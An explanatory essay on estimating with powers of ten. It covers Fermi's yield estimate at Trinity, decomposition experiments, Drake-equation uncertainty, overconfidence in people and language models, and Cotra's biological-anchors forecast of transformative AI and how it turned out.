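# Thinking in orders of magnitude: estimating with powers of ten

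## What an order of magnitude is, and how Fermi estimated the first atomic bomb

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A thousand is one order of magnitude larger than a hundred and three orders of magnitude larger than one. Two quantities differ by n orders of magnitude when one is 10^n times the other. People who use the phrase often, such as AI forecasters, shorten it to OOM. Thinking in orders of magnitude means working out roughly which power of ten a quantity is before trying to be more precise. It also means measuring growth and error as ratios. A guess of 50 is off by a factor of two if the true value is 100, and so is a guess of 50 million if the true value is 100 million, even though the first guess misses by 50 and the second by 50 million.

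Orders of magnitude fit naturally on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A number's position is its base-10 logarithm, the power to which you raise ten to get it, so 2 is at about 0.3 and 1,000 is at 3. Multiplying numbers means adding their positions, and orders of magnitude can be fractional. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude and a factor of five is about 0.7, which add up to 1, or a factor of ten. Anything that grows by a steady percentage plots as a straight line on this scale.

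People use "order of magnitude" in two slightly different ways. Two numbers are "within an order of magnitude" of each other if the larger is less than ten times the smaller. But an "order-of-magnitude estimate" is usually a number rounded to the nearest power of ten. The cutoff between rounding to 1 and rounding to 10 is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), or about 3.16. So 3 rounds to 1 and 4 rounds to 10, even though 3 and 4 are well within a factor of ten of each other. Rounding is the stricter standard, because numbers that round to the same power of ten are always within a factor of ten of each other, but the reverse is often false.

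Physics students learn to think in orders of magnitude by solving Fermi problems, which come with almost no data. The answer is a Fermi estimate, a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity built from a few simpler quantities that one can guess or measure. The classic example is estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. In *Cinema, Fermi Problems, & General Education*, Efthimiou and Llewellyn split this into the city's population, the number of families, the share of families with a piano, the tunings a piano gets each year and the tunings one tuner can do. They teach physics to students of other subjects, and they allow a wide choice of starting facts as long as the solver does not simply look up the main quantity. For example, a solver can estimate the distance to the Sun from the fact that sunlight takes eight minutes to arrive. This gives 144 million kilometres, against a true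 average of about 150 million.

Outside physics, many readers meet the idea as a "mental model", a general-purpose concept for making decisions. An older copy of Farnam Street's *Mental Models*, a popular web list of about a hundred of them, is on Thrive Global. It includes "Order of magnitude" under "Numeracy", with the advice that thinking this way "can help us escape useless precision". The 2025 version no longer has it among the mathematics models. The old entry's example was whether the next galaxy is about a million or a billion miles away. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 10^19 miles away, which is ten orders of magnitude more than a billion.

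### Trinity, 16 July 1945

Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist after whom Fermi problems are named, made his most famous estimate at Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in the New Mexico desert. He was at the base camp, about ten miles (16 km) from the explosion. In his memorandum, *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, reproduced on the website Atomic Archive, he wrote that the air blast reached him after about 40 seconds. He dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after the blast passed. There was no wind, so he could measure how far the blast moved them, which was about 2½ metres. He estimated that this corresponded to the blast from ten thousand tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons.

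Fermi left no derivation of his estimate. The physicist Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, could find no one else who had explained how Fermi got from a distance in metres to a yield in kilotons, and tried to reconstruct the step from the blast theory of the time.

The expansion of air heated by the bomb is too small to explain how far Fermi's scraps of paper moved. As the hot air expanded, it pushed the surrounding air outwards. For 10 kilotons, the extra volume would fill a half-sphere about 450 metres in radius. Spread over the surface of a half-sphere 16 km in radius, it makes a layer about 10 centimetres thick, so the paper should have moved about 10 centimetres. Even 25 kilotons would give only 25 centimetres, a tenth of what Fermi saw, and refining the inputs would not make up a factor of ten.

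The blast wave does better. After 16 km it was weak, close to an ordinary sound wave, and travelled at about 340 metres per second. When the front of such a wave arrives, the air suddenly starts to move outwards, slows to a stop, and then moves back. Katz puts the thickness of the outward-moving part at about 500 metres. If the air slows steadily from its peak speed to zero while that part passes, its average speed is half the peak, and the peak follows from the shift of the paper:

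peak air speed = 2 × 2.5 m × 340 m/s ÷ 500 m = 3.4 m/s

That is a gentle breeze, but it moves a lot of air. A half-spherical shell 16 km in radius and 500 metres thick holds about 8 × 10^11 cubic metres of air, and at Trinity's altitude each cubic metre has a mass of about a kilogram. At 3.4 metres per second, a kilogram carries 5.8 joules of energy of motion. The speed tapers off through the shell, so the average energy per kilogram is a third of that. This energy doubles twice, because the squeezed air stores as much energy as the moving air carries, and the returning part of the wave holds roughly as much as the outgoing part. The total is about 6 × 10^12 joules, or 1.5 kilotons.

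The 1.5 kilotons is only the energy still in the blast wave at 16 km. To get the bomb's total yield, Fermi needed to know what share of its energy this was, since the rest had gone into radiation and hot air. A formula by Bethe, Kirkwood and Penney, in a 1944 Los Alamos report, gives about 15%. Dividing 1.5 kilotons by 0.15 gives a total yield of 10 kilotons.

The reconstruction is plausible, though Katz knew in advance what answer he had to reach. The figure of 500 metres also relies on calculations in a 1947 report, and Fermi may not have had those calculations in July 1945. He could have worked out a thickness from simpler theory before the test, or judged by eye how long the outward push lasted. The arithmetic shows at most that someone with Fermi's knowledge and some scraps of paper could have arrived at 10 kilotons.

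### How close he came

The US government's official figure for Trinity's yield is 21 kilotons. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, put it at 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. They analysed thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. The short-lived fission products that the original team measured in 1945 have since decayed into stable isotopes, and modern instruments can detect the tiny surplus of these isotopes in the glass. Selby and colleagues used the ratio of fissions to leftover plutonium to work out how much of the bomb's fuel had fissioned.

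An estimate can be scored by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. Fermi's error ratio is 2.1 against the official yield and 2.5 against the reassessment, or 0.3 to 0.4 OOM. His estimate passes by either usage of the phrase, since 10, 21 and 24.8 all round to 10 to the nearest power of ten. Some of the gap is not a mistake, because Fermi's scraps of paper responded only to the blast, while the later figures also count the energy released as heat and nuclear radiation. Katz therefore regards Fermi's number as a lower bound.

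Estimates made with better equipment have not always been more accurate. Official estimates have ranged from about 18 to 21 kilotons, and the original radiochemists put their uncertainty at about 20%, mostly because the mixture of debris varied between samples. In the 1990s, two university groups measured radioactive caesium in trinitite with gamma-ray detectors. They used the same method of analysis, but one got 13 kilotons and the other averaged 40.

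Fermi's result was also fragile. Put the steps above into a single expression, and the yield is proportional to

(distance² × shift of the paper²) ÷ (thickness of the wave × blast share)

The formula squares the shift, so an error in the shift doubles on a logarithmic scale. The official history of Los Alamos gives the shift as 2½ feet instead of 2½ metres. Anyone who put that figure into the formula would get 0.9 kilotons, because a shift too small by a factor of 3.3 makes the answer too small by a factor of 11.

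The blast share enters the estimate only once, but someone in 1945 could have got it wrong more easily than any other number. Between 1944 and 1947, Los Alamos staff calculated the blast numerically on IBM machines. Extended slightly to Fermi's distance, their results imply that only 1.6% of the energy was still in the wave. Dividing 1.5 kilotons by 0.016 gives a yield of about 90 kilotons. Katz calls that yield impossible and suspects that the calculation lost energy through an artefact of the numerical method. A rough check on the fuel also suggests that the yield is too high. Selby and colleagues give the core's mass as about 6 kilograms and the energy of fission as 18.2 kilotons per kilogram of plutonium, so complete fission of the core would have released about 109 kilotons. If one ignores the uranium around the core, a yield of 90 kilotons would have required more than four-fifths of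 the plutonium to split, whereas the measured yield requires less than a quarter.

The other inputs were sound but could not compensate for this error, and the answer moved by almost exactly as many orders of magnitude as the bad input did. The resulting estimate of 90 is still "within an order of magnitude" of the truth, because it is only 3.6 times 24.8. It fails only the stricter test, because it rounds to 100 rather than 10. Landing within an order of magnitude is therefore less impressive than it sounds. One famous success is also poor evidence of how such estimates usually turn out, which can be judged only by having many people estimate many quantities.

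Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons agrees with a recent measurement only by coincidence, because he was estimating the whole explosion and the measurement covers only part of it. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, measured caesium and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite and inferred a yield of 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, which they attribute to fission in the plutonium core alone. They do not revise the official total of 21 kilotons. An earlier estimate they cite attributes about 6.5 of those to fission in the heavy shell of natural uranium around the core, and 14.5 to the core itself. Their own figure for the core is probably low, because they assumed that caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass in equal proportions, although caesium is much more volatile. They acknowledge that this biases the yield downwards. Selby and colleagues had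 already objected to caesium on similar grounds and relied on zirconium, which condenses along with plutonium.

### Counting computation and growth

AI forecasters apply the same arithmetic to computation. Their unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers also rate hardware in FLOP per second, which is a speed rather than a total. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^7 seconds, about four months, performs 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying the speed by the time only requires adding the exponents, 15 and 7, which are the positions of the two numbers on a logarithmic scale.

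Models improve partly through more compute and partly through better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters call this second kind of improvement algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. If developers train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and their methods need a tenth of the compute that the reference year's methods needed for the same result, the model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is the more certain of the two factors because developers can count the operations in a training run. The gain from better methods has to be inferred by comparing old methods with new ones, and it depends on which kind of performance is compared.

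To convert yearly growth into OOMs, take the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. Dividing a distance in OOMs by the yearly rate then gives the time needed to cover it. A thousandfold increase, for example, is 3 OOMs:

| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (doubling every two years) | 0.15 | 20 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 10 |
| 3.2 times | 0.5 | 6 |
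| 10 times | 1 | 3 |

When quantities multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. If training compute grows 3.2-fold a year, which is about 0.5 OOM, and better methods contribute another 3.2-fold, effective compute grows by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 OOM a year, or tenfold.

Errors in an annual growth rate also compound each year. Fermi didn't have this problem because he was measuring a single explosion. Growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.4 OOM, and growth of 3.2 times is 0.5. A forecaster who confuses the two is off by about a quarter after one year and by a factor of ten after ten years.

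## Does multiplying rough guesses give better estimates?

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) argues that people know more about unfamiliar quantities than they first think. Its example is a new magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people asked how many copies it would sell in a year would say they have no idea, but they would also say that 100 million is too high and 1,000 too low.

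Those bounds are five orders of magnitude apart. One way to combine them is to take their geometric mean, √(10^3 × 10^8), or about 316,000. The ordinary average, about 50 million, is a poor compromise because it is half the upper bound but 50,000 times the lower one. The geometric mean is a factor of 316 from each bound, so if the bounds are right, the estimate is off by at most that factor. It suits someone who has no reason to favour one power of ten over another. Anyone who suspects that few people raise exotic animals should guess lower.

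An estimate that could be off by a factor of 316 is still very rough. Decomposition may reduce this error. It means splitting a quantity into factors, estimating each one and multiplying the estimates. For the magazine, the factors could be the number of households in the country, the share that keep exotic animals, the share of those that would subscribe, and the number of issues a year. Whether this beats a direct guess depends on how large the errors in the factors are and whether they cancel.

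### How errors combine

When factors multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an estimate has five factors, each typically off by a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. Their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of factors, which gives √5 × 0.3 = 0.67 OOM, a factor of about 4.7. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because someone who is optimistic about one factor may well be optimistic about the others. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical total error is a factor of about 15. If all five errors are in the same direction, the total is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 OOM, a factor of 32.

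The lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) illustrate the cancellation with a deliberately crude model. It assumes that people who guess an unfamiliar number get its exponent wrong by a third, so they would guess 10^12 as either 10^8 or 10^16. If the quantity is split into 16 equal factors of 10^0.75, they would guess each factor as either 10^0.5 or 10^1. In the notes, the products of four random sets of such guesses are 10^10.5, 10^13, 10^11.5 and 10^10.5. These miss by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, whereas a direct guess misses by 4.

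All of that improvement comes from errors canceling out. Each of the 16 guesses is off by 0.25 OOM, and if they were all off in the same direction, the total error would be 4 OOM again. The model also assumes that people make small errors when guessing small numbers, but the size of a number depends on its unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco is a much larger number in inches than in miles.

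Each factor added to a decomposition brings its own error, so the five-factor estimate above, with its typical error of 4.7, is worth making only if a direct guess would have a larger error.

### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help with large numbers that people have little feel for. One embarrassing example came from a 1975 paper that Armstrong co-wrote, which gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion. The real number was 66.5 million, but other papers repeated the wrong figure and nobody questioned it.

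To test the idea, the researchers recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned people either to guess each quantity directly or to estimate factors the researchers had chosen (decomposition). Six of the answers were in the millions or billions, and four were about 4,000 or less. The table gives the typical error ratio (the geometric mean across people) for each method. The last column is the first ratio divided by the second, so a number below 1 means decomposition made the estimates worse.

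| Quantity (US unless stated) | Direct guess | Decomposed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Area in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.74 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.26 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.71 |
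| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Number of presidents so far | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.54 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.10 |

Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. The worst result was for the number of Argentine immigrants, where people disagreed about each factor as much as about the answer. Multiplying the factors widened the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of their estimates from 1 to 2.1 orders of magnitude. The median guess for one factor, the US population, was off by a factor of two. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that in practice one could look that number up.

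The paper reports "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy" for the six large problems, but this is a mistake. The figure comes from subtracting each decomposed error ratio from the direct one and taking the median of the six differences. The middle two differences are 7.38 and 32.18, which average 19.78. But a fall in the error ratio from 120 to 100 is also a difference of 20, and it is only a 1.2-fold improvement. Dividing the ratios, as in the table, puts the median between 1.74 and 6.6, which is 3.4 by the geometric mean or 4.2 by the ordinary average. The same mistake exaggerates the loss of accuracy for small quantities, which the paper gives as 458%. Dividing the ratios gives a median loss of about 1.4-fold.

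Even the corrected figures are uncertain. The gains for shoes and trousers and the loss for *TV Guide* could all be due to chance, and among the small quantities, the only statistically clear loss was for Argentine immigrants. The typical error ratio of 1.86 for car accidents also looks too low. The true number was 24.1 million, but the paper reports that a quarter of the decomposed estimates were at or below about 1.2 million and another quarter were at or above 63 million. Those two quarters alone would make the typical error ratio at least 2.7, so the 1.86 and the quartiles cannot both be right.

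Still, a gain of about three- or fourfold fits the older data that MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed. In the 1975 experiment, decomposition cut the median error ratio on three large, uncertain quantities from 18.0 to 5.7, a 3.2-fold improvement. In a 1988 experiment, the ratio fell much further, from 99.3 to 3.0 on six such quantities, but there they first averaged each group's estimates. Averaging does little to improve direct guesses when most people err in the same direction, as they did with car accidents, where three-quarters of direct guesses were below about 1.5 million.

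More recent experiments also favour decomposition, though by less. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people into online chat groups of four. They told half the groups to break each problem into parts and the other half to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that decomposed had smaller errors, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a further experiment, people who decomposed problems alone also improved on their first guesses, but less than half as much as people who did it in groups. That experiment had no comparison group that thought again without decomposing, so some of the solo improvement may come from the second try.

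In one of their example conversations, a group estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk by comparing it to a building with 20 floors and 15 steps per floor, which makes 300. Someone thought that was too many, so they settled on 250. The true number is 206, so the instinct to go lower was right, and it didn't come from the multiplication. People's direct sense of the answer was also worth keeping in the *TV Guide* case. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later overview of the method, recommends splitting the same quantity in several different ways and reconciling the results, which makes it easier to notice when one set of factors is badly wrong.

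### Multiplying ranges instead of single guesses

So far, each factor has been a single best guess. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed that this can be seriously misleading when the question is how likely something is. The paradox is named after a question Fermi asked at Los Alamos in 1950, five years after his estimate at Trinity: if the galaxy has so many stars, where is everybody? People usually approach this with the Drake equation, which calculates the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

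Sandberg and colleagues start with a toy example. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

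To keep the uncertainty, a computer picks a random value between 0 and 0.2 for each of the nine factors, multiplies them, calculates the chance of an empty galaxy, and repeats this many times. The galaxy comes out empty 21.45% of the time. Using single guesses gave a probability more than 42 orders of magnitude too low.

The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. But much of that mean comes from a few runs in which most factors happen to be high, and in half of the runs the expected number is below about nine. If even a few of the nine factors are close to zero, the product is tiny, however reasonable the others are. Someone who multiplies nine best guesses and treats the answer as known has ruled out those cases without evidence.

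The remedy is to give each factor a probability distribution and multiply the distributions. When Sandberg and colleagues did this for the real Drake equation, they got a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, before taking into account that nobody has detected another civilisation.

This method still relies on guesses, now about the widths of the distributions instead of the best values. Most of the uncertainty comes from how readily life begins, and "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the underlying rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The paper also uses a method that avoids this choice, picking each factor at random from values that other scientists had published. This lowers the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to 30%, and the chance that we are alone in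 the observable universe from 38% to 10%. The exact answer depends heavily on the widths, but both methods make an empty galaxy unsurprising, which is enough to support the argument.

The gap between mean and median appears in more ordinary estimates too. A product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. One order of magnitude (OOM) is 2.3 on that scale, so the mean is about 1.9 times the median when the standard deviation is half an OOM, 14 times at 1 OOM, and 40,000 times at 2 OOM. "The best estimate" is therefore ambiguous when the uncertainty is large. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is what matters for a total or an average cost, and unlikely but enormous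 values can dominate it.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Multiplying distributions helps only if they are wide enough, and people tend to make them too narrow. In the 1994 experiment, people who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Decomposing the problem made people a little less confident, but they still expected 32.6% of their answers to be that close when only 9.0% were.

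Language models have had the same problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from questions in the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The correct answers are powers of ten. They asked the models for ranges that should contain the truth 99% of the time, and on average the ranges contained it 65% of the time. They say they tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.5-Haiku and Grok-3-mini, but their results list a version of Grok 4 instead of Grok-3-mini. Three open models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, were also overconfident. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the 65% figure may not apply to current ones.

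Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty barely changed the results. Its ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%. The method that worked was to check the ranges against questions with known answers, measure how far outside them the true answers fell, and widen all later ranges to match. Since the answers are exponents, this means dividing the lower end of every range and multiplying the upper end by the same factor. People can do this too if they keep a record of their past estimates.

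Experts also make enormous errors, and consulting more experts does not necessarily help. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are fat-tailed, with extreme values so frequent that the average error may never stabilize, however many forecasts one collects. It recommends asking experts for probability distributions and combining those. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) makes a similar argument using 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts of quantities whose true values later became known. In a related set of 49 expert panels, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced this to 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2.

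Some of that improvement probably comes from dropping the ordinary average. If nine experts guess 100 and a tenth guesses 10 billion, the ordinary average is about a billion, while the geometric mean is about 630 and the median is 100. Cooke's 2025 comparison does not include the geometric mean of the experts' guesses, so it does not show how much of the gain requires full distributions and how much would come from averaging on a logarithmic scale alone.

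## Cotra's biological anchors: forecasting AI from the computation in brains and evolution

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used powers of ten to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and more concretely as AI that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy funds work on risks from AI, and mainly wanted to know whether there was a real chance of transformative AI arriving within 10 to 20 years.

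Earlier forecasters had compared computers with the brain directly. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Cotra thought such forecasts left out the computation needed to find the right program, without which a computer fast enough to run a brain is no use. In modern AI, developers find that program by training a model, which takes far more computation than running it. So she asked how much training compute a transformative model would need, and when a developer could afford it.

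### How much a brain computes

Every anchor in Cotra's model depends on an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, as Scott Alexander reports in his summary *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Cotra explained the central figure of 10^15, itself a Fermi estimate, in an interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also compute internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to account for most of the total. People who reject the estimate usually think it leaves out some of the brain's computation.

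Cotra then multiplied this estimate by ten, which gave a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second. Human technology tends to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than its natural counterpart, as cameras are compared with eyes. But a transformative model could do without some human abilities, which she thought might reduce the requirement by one order of magnitude.

### The six anchors

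A biological anchor is a quantity of computation taken from biology and used to guess the training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six. Three of them, the neural network anchors, assume that developers train a brain-sized model much as they trained models in 2020:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra called the middle factor the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, while a model that learns by running year-long projects needs a year for each data point. She considered anything from one second to 32 years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

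The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. From past training runs, Cotra estimated that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. She expected a transformative model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each takes 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the product is

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

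Her model draws each factor from a distribution instead of using one value, and the median for this anchor comes out somewhat lower, at 3 × 10^34. The full set is:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
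| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second over 10^9 seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI models learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She also reduced the probability of any requirement below 10^27 FLOP, since a company would probably have trained such a model already if it cost so little, which raised the median to 10^28.

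For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

Summaries of the report often give different numbers. Alexander's later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), mentions five anchors and puts evolution at 10^45 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) attributes that figure to Ege Erdil, who converted the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into computation, assuming the least energy per operation that physics allows. When Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the energy efficiency of real brains and bodies, they got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure.

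A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI gives 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one. Rounding probably explains these figures. Each horizon is three orders of magnitude from the next, so the medians should be roughly 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37, and 3 is so close to the logarithmic midpoint between 1 and 10 that it can be rounded up or down. Alexander's 2022 figures of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 match the shortest horizon in each range.

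Cotra told Filan that her overall distribution for the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She called the anchors' weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics objected to the weights rather than the anchors. Giving every anchor the same weight left the median date roughly unchanged but raised the probability of AI arriving within five or ten years.

### From a requirement to a date

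In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^35 FLOP would have cost a billion billion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. These trends would multiply effective compute by about 1.3, 1.3 and 1.4 a year, for combined growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

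A simplified version of the forecast needs only one division. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and a requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude more. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap at Cotra's rate and at two faster rates discussed below, and how changing the requirement by a factor of 100 affects the result.

| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Years to close 12 OOMs | Shift in the date if the target moves by 2 OOMs |
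|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 30 | 5 years |
| 3.6 times | 0.56 | 22 | 3.6 years |
| 10.7 times | 1.03 | 12 | 1.9 years |

The first row gives 2050. Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

The close match is partly luck, because growth in her model is not constant. Spending starts from the roughly $1 million that DeepMind spent on AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, and rises much faster before 2025 than after. It cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. If that economy is the United States and grows by 3% a year, spending would hit the limit in the early 2040s and then grow only as fast as GDP. The price of computation levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude, which would take 50 years, and algorithmic progress has a limit that depends on the anchor. If none of the anchors is large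 enough, she assumes there will be no transformative AI this century.

An error of a factor of 100 in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by only a few years. But the short and long horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about 18 years of growth at Cotra's rate. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the same gap takes only seven years, so the faster compute grows, the less the choice of anchor affects the forecast.

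In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated that AI able to do all tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His median estimate for crossing those four orders of magnitude was three years, which would require effective compute to grow about 20-fold a year.

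### How the forecast turned out

In 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. By 2026, Alexander considered her original date implausible and said current opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. His explanation relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update*, which replaced the inputs to Davidson's model with newer measurements from Epoch AI.

Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices but had expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the measured rate was about 200%. This means the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 3 each year instead of 1.3.

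Alexander also writes that they expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, when it actually got 10.7 times better. The 3.6 is a mistake, because elsewhere in the same article it is the measured growth in training compute, which is multiplied by 3.0 for better algorithms to get the 10.7. The forecast was for effective compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year, which is the product of Cotra's three trends and also the figure Crox gives for Davidson's model. Crox puts the measured rate at about 12-fold. The forecast was therefore further off than Alexander says.

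Algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall, since growing 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold adds 0.36 OOM a year. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold, which adds another 0.28. Part of this came from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because 1.9 is her rate for the years after 2025 and she expected compute to grow faster before then. Correcting only the algorithmic rate makes effective compute grow 5.6-fold a year, which closes the 12-OOM gap in 16 years, in 2036 instead of 2050.

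With the new inputs, Davidson's model predicts full automation around 2030. The date is earlier partly because growth is faster and partly because Crox cut the compute required for AGI from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP. At the measured growth rate, that cut alone brings the date forward by nearly four years.

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on a set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet, so she lengthened the halving time to two to three years.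 She also wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her forecast.

Her adjustment made the error worse, but most of it was already in the study. A halving time of 16 months means 1.7-fold progress a year, still far below 3.0. The study measured how little computation researchers needed to repeat an old result, and Alexander points out that progress is much slower on easy tasks like this than at the frontier. Even 3.0 may be too low. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives about 4-fold a year, or perhaps 6.3-fold after allowing for methods whose advantage grows with scale, though both figures are very uncertain.

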